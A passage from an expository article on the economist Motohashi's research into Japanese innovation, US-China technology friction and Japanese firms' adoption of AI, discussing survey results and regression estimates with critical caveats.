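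Companies that practice open innovation still need their own laboratories. Hiroshi Shimizu, who studies innovation at Waseda University, argued in a discussion in RIETI's magazine that companies need strong research of their own because university research becomes harder to keep up with as it improves. Motohashi's own results on research spending and company scientists are consistent with this. He wanted companies to stop doing everything alone, not to give up their own research, and his evidence supports that advice.

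Motohashi illustrated Japan's decline with its share of the world economy, which had fallen from 15 per cent in 2000 to 9 per cent in 2010 and which he expected to reach 4 per cent in 2030. By 2024 it was already a little under 4 per cent, with a GDP of about $4 trillion out of a world total of about $110 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund. But much of the fall came from the yen, which weakened from about 88 to the dollar in 2010 to about 151 in 2024. At the 2010 exchange rate, Japan's share would still have been about 6 per cent. Because the share depends so much on the exchange rate, it is a poor measure of how well Japanese industry competes.

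The 2014 book also urged companies to develop separate business models for emerging economies, a subject Motohashi covered in a textbook, *Global Business Strategy* (2015). The textbook explains how multinational companies enter such markets, especially China and India, and includes case studies of Japanese firms such as the cosmetics maker Shiseido. He thought Japanese head offices controlled their foreign subsidiaries so tightly that the subsidiaries could invent little with local universities and companies.

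### Japan between the United States and China

By 2025 the United States and China were restricting each other's access to advanced technology. Motohashi discussed Japan's options that July at a RIETI seminar, *Japan's Response to U.S.-China High-Tech Friction* (2025), using a new comparison of how companies in the three countries turn technology into products. He and a co-author, Zhu, had collected text from the patents and websites of listed companies. Their software converted each company's patents into a list of numbers *T*, a vector that represents its technology, and the product descriptions on its website into another vector, *P*. They then estimated a matrix *A* for each country and type of company, so that

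*P* ≈ *AT*.

The matrix describes which products companies tend to make from which technologies. To compare Japan with the United States, Motohashi and Zhu applied the American matrix to Japanese companies' technology and measured the angle between the predicted products and the actual ones. A wider angle means the two countries differ more in the products they make from similar technology. Among established domestic companies, the average angle was 43.6 degrees between Japan and the United States, 49.5 between Japan and China, and 49.9 between the United States and China.

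They also compared emerging companies with established ones within each country, and found that the angle between the two groups was 28.2 degrees in the United States, 26.1 in Japan and 25.0 in China. In *U.S.-China High Tech Friction and Japan's Response*, Motohashi took this to mean that new companies did the most to open up new technologies and markets in the United States, and the least in China.

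This ranking is shaky. The seminar slides list 1,358 emerging companies with patents in the United States and 1,354 in China, but only 98 in Japan, an average of fewer than five for each of the 21 industries compared. The Japanese angle also varied widely between industries, with a standard deviation of 7.1 degrees, over three times the gap between Japan and the United States. A wide angle shows only that new companies make different products from old ones, and those products need not be more original. In China, subsidies may also have affected what companies chose to patent.

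Motohashi combined these results with other evidence to rate each country at three stages:

| Country | Science | Science innovation | Business innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Medium | Medium | Medium to strong, in machinery |
| China | Strong and growing fast | Weak | Strong in certain fields, such as AI |
| United States | Strong | Strong | Medium to strong, in IT and biotechnology |

He argued that Japan, which produces only a third to a quarter as much leading research as either rival, can't match their spending and has to attract money and researchers from abroad. He therefore opposed security restrictions on basic research. Japan's government had begun funding 20 fields of critical technology under a 2022 law on economic security, and universities faced stricter export checks when taking in foreign researchers. Motohashi wanted the state to protect military technology under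 clear rules and leave published research free. He argued that it could restrict investment later, once a discovery had become a usable technology and officials could see its military uses.

His emphasis had changed since 2022. In *Comparative analysis of science and technology competitiveness* (2022), Motohashi also wanted more international research, especially in AI, but called for tighter rules against leaks and a system to track research in sensitive fields. Such tracking would have to begin before anyone knew what the research might lead to, and his later proposal largely avoids tracking research that early. But if the government waits, a discovery with military uses may already be public before it acts.

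At the seminar, Motohashi recommended that Japanese companies join American networks of start-ups and investors, and that they bring Chinese discoveries to market through places such as Shenzhen. The second recommendation depends on China remaining weak at turning science into products. Takuya Fukumoto, the METI official who responded to the talk, said China was putting a great deal of money and people into this work, and mentioned AI, synthetic biology and batteries. Motohashi thought China was probably now making the greatest effort of the three countries. If that effort succeeds, Chinese companies will have less need of Japanese partners.

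## How Japanese firms use AI and data

Motohashi's comparison of computer networks in Japan and the United States did not measure how companies had reorganised. Nearly two decades later, his survey on artificial intelligence covered companies' data, staff and organisation as well as the technology.

### Complementary assets

Complementary assets are the data, skilled people and organisation that a firm needs to benefit from a technology. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that forecasts demand. The software needs several years of sales records in a consistent form. Someone has to know that last July's jump in bottled water sales came from a burst water main and not from the heat. The buyers then have to change their orders when the forecast changes, even if another department produces the forecast. A chain that lacks any of these may still throw away as much food as before after adopting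 AI.

Motohashi pays particular attention to data because rivals can't easily copy it, whereas developers publish the code of many AI models, so competitors can use the same ones. In *AI Use by Japanese Firms* (2024), Motohashi and Kim YoungGak, an economist at Senshu University, apply this to generative AI. Generative AI works without a company's own data, but it gives the company no advantage over competitors unless the company adapts it with its own information. Their example of a company that built up its own data is Komatsu, which first put GPS in its construction machines to prevent theft. It later added sensors and used their data to tell customers when a machine needed maintenance and how to run it on less energy.

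Motohashi's main concern about how Japanese firms were organised was that departments ran their own computer systems and did not share the data, so factory staff might never learn what sales staff knew about faults in the factory's products.

### Earlier work on big data and AI

Motohashi began studying AI through his work on big data, the very large datasets that companies collect from machines, websites and customers. In 2016 he published a survey of how Japanese manufacturers used big data, with an English version in 2017. He found that some manufacturers had benefited greatly from sharing data across the whole company, especially data on how customers used their products. Companies were cautious with their own data because analysis kept revealing new uses for it.

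Besides his 2024 survey about companies that use AI, Motohashi has studied the people who create it. Two papers listed on EconPapers, from 2018 and 2020, link scientific articles to patents to trace how AI science and AI technology developed together. A 2024 paper uses web data to study how AI start-ups raise money.

### The 2024 survey

RIETI sent the questionnaire to 5,000 companies between January and March 2024 and received 650 usable replies. Motohashi and Kim wanted to study companies that used AI rather than estimate how many there were, so they looked for companies that probably used it. They trained a statistical model on companies with at least ten patents to predict, from the text of a company's website, what share of its patents involved AI. They then used the model to score more than 90,000 companies. The questionnaire went to 2,493 listed companies, whatever their score, and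 to the 2,507 unlisted companies with the highest scores.

Of the 641 companies in the RIETI survey that said whether they had introduced AI, 137 (21.4 per cent) had. About 55 per cent of the AI users had adopted generative AI. The share using AI was probably lower among all Japanese companies, since nearly four in ten replies came from information and software businesses. In a government survey for 2023, which Motohashi and Kim cite, 16.9 per cent of companies with at least 100 employees had introduced AI or internet-connected devices.

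Motohashi and Kim say in their abstract that AI users are relatively young companies and that large companies do not necessarily adopt AI more, but their figures don't quite support this. The median AI user had 442 employees and was 40 years old, while the median non-user had 71 employees and was 36. AI use was most common among companies 11 to 20 years old and companies over 80.

About a third of the users had AI in manufacturing or construction, and 22 per cent used it in management, operations or customer service. What they wanted from it depended on the work. Research departments mostly wanted to search for information, factories to monitor and control equipment, and purchasing departments to make predictions. Companies rated the benefits from 1 (none at all) to 5 (large), with 3 as the neutral answer:

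| Benefit | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Less routine work | 3.93 |
| More satisfied customers | 3.65 |
| New businesses or business ideas | 3.41 |
| New products and services | 3.28 |
| New customers | 3.21 |
| Lower costs from cutting staff | 3.04 |

AI had thus saved work but, on average, had not cut staff costs much. Only 13 per cent of the companies reported better stock control.

Of the companies with a department in charge of using data across the whole business, 41 per cent had AI, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Motohashi and Kim saw this as a sign that AI was encouraging companies to share data between departments. But the department may equally have come before AI, and large companies are more likely to have both.

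The best-known finding is about the skills AI staff need. Motohashi and Kim asked companies how important it was for these staff to know information processing, programming, statistics and the company's own business. Companies that used AI ranked knowledge of the business first, and many said they were short of it. Non-users put relatively more weight on combinations of technical skills, including programming. Motohashi and Kim concluded that technical skills were the hurdle that kept non-users from adopting AI.

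The answers do not establish this, because the companies were rating skills rather than explaining why they had no AI. They may have had less experience. A company can pay a contractor to write a program, but the contractor won't know which production-line faults are expensive, and a company may only discover this once it has tried. The staffing figures fit that explanation. Of the 115 users that described their AI staff, 91 per cent used their own people and 30 per cent brought in outsiders.

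### Which assets for which purpose?

In *Empirical Analysis of AI Use and Its Business Impact*, Kim and Motohashi (2025) used the same survey to examine which assets are associated with which benefits. They grouped six of the ratings into three purposes: efficiency (routine work and staff costs), marketing (new customers and customer satisfaction), and innovation (new products and new businesses). A company scored two points for each large benefit and one for each moderate benefit, so its score *S* for each purpose ranged from 0 to 4.

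They measured four assets. For staff skills, they averaged each company's ratings, from 1 to 3, of how adequate its skills were, giving more weight to the skills it thought important. Internal data is how many of three kinds of data the company fed into its AI: employee, sales and customer records. External data is the same count for official statistics, outside surveys and data collected from websites. The last measure is whether the company had a company-wide data department.

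A score of 4 is better than a score of 2 but need not mean twice the benefit, so Kim and Motohashi used an ordered logit, which relies only on the order of the scores. For each level *k* from 0 to 3 it assumes

Pr(*S* > *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*ₖ − *βx*)),

where *x* stands for the assets together with the company's size and industry, *β* for their effects and *c*ₖ for the threshold a company must pass to score above *k*. One more unit of an asset multiplies the odds of a higher score by exp(*β*). These are the estimates for 107 companies, with an asterisk where the result passes the usual 5 per cent test:

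| Asset | Efficiency | Marketing | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skills | −0.29 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Internal data | 0.94* | 0.40* | 0.10 |
| External data | −0.14 | 0.64* | 0.72* |
| Company-wide data department | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.52 |

Each additional kind of internal data multiplied the odds of a higher efficiency score by about 2.5, and each additional kind of external data doubled the odds of a higher innovation score. Kim and Motohashi attribute the difference to the type of work. A system that drafts internal documents or monitors a production line performs one narrow task using the company's own records, and suppliers sell many such systems ready-made. A company looking for a new product also needs information about what is happening outside the company.

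Skills and organisation do nothing by themselves in these estimates, which seems to contradict the whole idea. But an asset can matter by making another one more useful, and Kim and Motohashi tested for this by multiplying pairs of assets together. In one version, the effect of an additional kind of internal data on innovation was

−1.32 + 0.77 × staff skills.

The effect of a company's own data is negative at the lowest skill rating, reaches zero at about 1.7 and is clearly positive at 3. The average company was rated 1.9, just above the point where its data began to help. The pattern was the same for marketing but not for efficiency. These results are the evidence for the paper's conclusion that companies need data scientists, people who can analyse data and understand the business, to get new products or customers from their own records.

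The data department mattered in a similar way. External data had almost no effect on innovation in companies without one (−0.06), but an effect of 1.09 in companies with one. For marketing, the effects were −0.43 and 0.98. These estimates suggest that external data helps marketing more when a company has a data department, but Kim and Motohashi's conclusion calls the two substitutes in marketing, meaning that a company with one has less need of the other.

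Kim and Motohashi also found that external data helped marketing less in companies with better staff. One possible reason is that sales teams can use ready-made customer software without specialists, but Kim and Motohashi suspect that their analysis did not fully account for differences between companies.

All these results are fragile. The sample has only 107 companies and the assets overlap heavily, so a few different answers could change the estimates. Several of the combined effects are only weakly significant in the fullest version of the model. The internal data measure also leaves out research, production and log data, although log data (automatic records of computer or machine activity) was the most common kind and research data came third. A company that used AI on its laboratory results would count as using no internal data, so the low figure for innovation may be a poor guide to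 the data that inventors use.

The companies reported the benefits themselves, perhaps through the managers who chose the AI. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether more data led to better results or good results led companies to add more data. The response rate was 13 per cent. Companies that replied had almost the same average website score as those that didn't (0.870 against 0.866), which suggests that the two groups were about equally likely to use AI, but they may have differed in how satisfied they were with it. The survey also predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which carry out multi-step tasks, including writing and running programs. Companies that use these agents may need fewer programmers than companies expected in early 2024.

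### Other Japanese evidence

Masayuki Morikawa, an economist at RIETI, has surveyed firms and workers. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Productivity*, Morikawa (2024) found that firms with more highly educated staff were more likely to use AI, and that firms using it had higher productivity and wages. This agrees with Motohashi's emphasis on people, although another explanation may be that successful firms can afford both graduates and AI.

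Unlike the RIETI survey of 2024, Morikawa's later study, *Artificial Intelligence and Robot Adoption and Productivity Dynamics* (2025), follows the same people over time. It surveyed 1,609 workers in the machinery industry in November 2024 and again a year later. The share using AI at work rose from 14.4 to 34.2 per cent. In 2025, users on average applied AI to 11.5 per cent of their work and thought it made that work 18.8 per cent more efficient. Multiplying the two figures for each person gives an average gain of 3.4 per cent for users, or 1.1 per cent for the industry when non-users are included.

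More experienced users reported larger gains. Among people who used AI in both years, the share of work they did with it rose from 13.3 to 17.6 per cent, and the efficiency gain rose from 21.1 to 25.6 per cent. People who had started within the year reported much smaller gains. Morikawa attributes this partly to learning and partly to the people with the most to gain having started first. If workers have to learn where AI helps in their own jobs, companies have good reason to value knowledge of the business.

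In *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?* (April 2026), Morikawa estimated that wider use of AI could add about 0.2 percentage points a year to economy-wide productivity growth over the next several years, with half of this coming from more efficient research. The addition would be considerable, since Japan's productivity was growing by less than 0.5 per cent a year. However, the estimate depends on workers' own judgements of how much time AI saves them.

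In *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026) measured AI by patent applications and productivity by company accounts, rather than using opinions. For the years 1994 to 2021, they linked METI's business survey to the patent database that Motohashi, a co-author of Kim's, helped to build. When they compared each firm with itself over time, a doubling of its accumulated AI patents was associated with about 1 per cent higher TFP, against about 0.3 per cent for other patents. The gain was larger among the biggest third of firms, and there was no clear gain among the smallest third.

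Productivity also dipped around the time a firm began developing AI and improved later. This could happen because firms have to pay for data, training and reorganisation before they see any return, or because they turned to AI when they were in difficulty. Inui and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gain. Their study supports Motohashi's argument only indirectly, because it covers firms that patent AI inventions and leaves out those that only buy AI, such as a bank that buys a chatbot.

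### The newest figures

Teikoku Databank's *34.5% of Companies Utilize Generative AI* (2026), published in May, gives the most recent figure for companies. The 34.5 per cent that used generative AI did so most often to write, summarise or correct text. Of these users, 86.7 per cent reported positive effects, and 18.8 per cent saw a widening gap in ability between employees. Half of the companies worried about the accuracy of its output. The 34.5 per cent is not comparable with the 21.4 per cent in the RIETI survey, which covered all kinds of AI in a selected group of companies.

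In *Early Adoption of Generative AI among SMEs*, Konishi and Kubo (2026) used accounting software records from about 87,000 small and medium-sized firms to track payments for services such as ChatGPT. First payments clustered in early 2023 in all 12 industries. Use then grew much faster in information technology and education than in construction or transport, and the ranking of industries hardly changed up to June 2025. Konishi and Kubo conclude that the kind of work a firm does matters more than when it started using these services. Their records understate total use because they miss free versions and AI built into other software. Access alone cannot explain the differences, since firms everywhere could buy the same services at the same time. This is consistent with Motohashi's view that buying the technology is only the first step.

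### Jobs, data protection and regulation

Motohashi discusses jobs most clearly in his 2025 paper with Kim. They accept that AI can replace people in routine tasks and mention the fear that it will eventually replace people more generally. But they argue that, at the current level of technology, data scientists still find the routine work and build systems to do it. Companies need more of these specialists as they collect more data and better models appear, and each new system makes further automation possible. Kim and Motohashi conclude that people, not AI, lead this process.

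The evidence on employment so far is mixed. Inui and colleagues found no significant fall in total employment at firms developing AI, but the share of highly skilled workers rose. Firms using AI in Morikawa's 2024 study thought it might reduce their employment. Kim and Motohashi's argument also depends on what AI can do, and AI agents can already do part of a data scientist's job.

Kim and Motohashi also warn that company records on employees and customers often contain personal information, and that a company adapting a language model with its own documents has to keep confidential material from leaking. They recommend a company-wide data department partly for this reason. The paper does not discuss government regulation or the safety of advanced AI, and Motohashi does not appear to have taken a public position on either.
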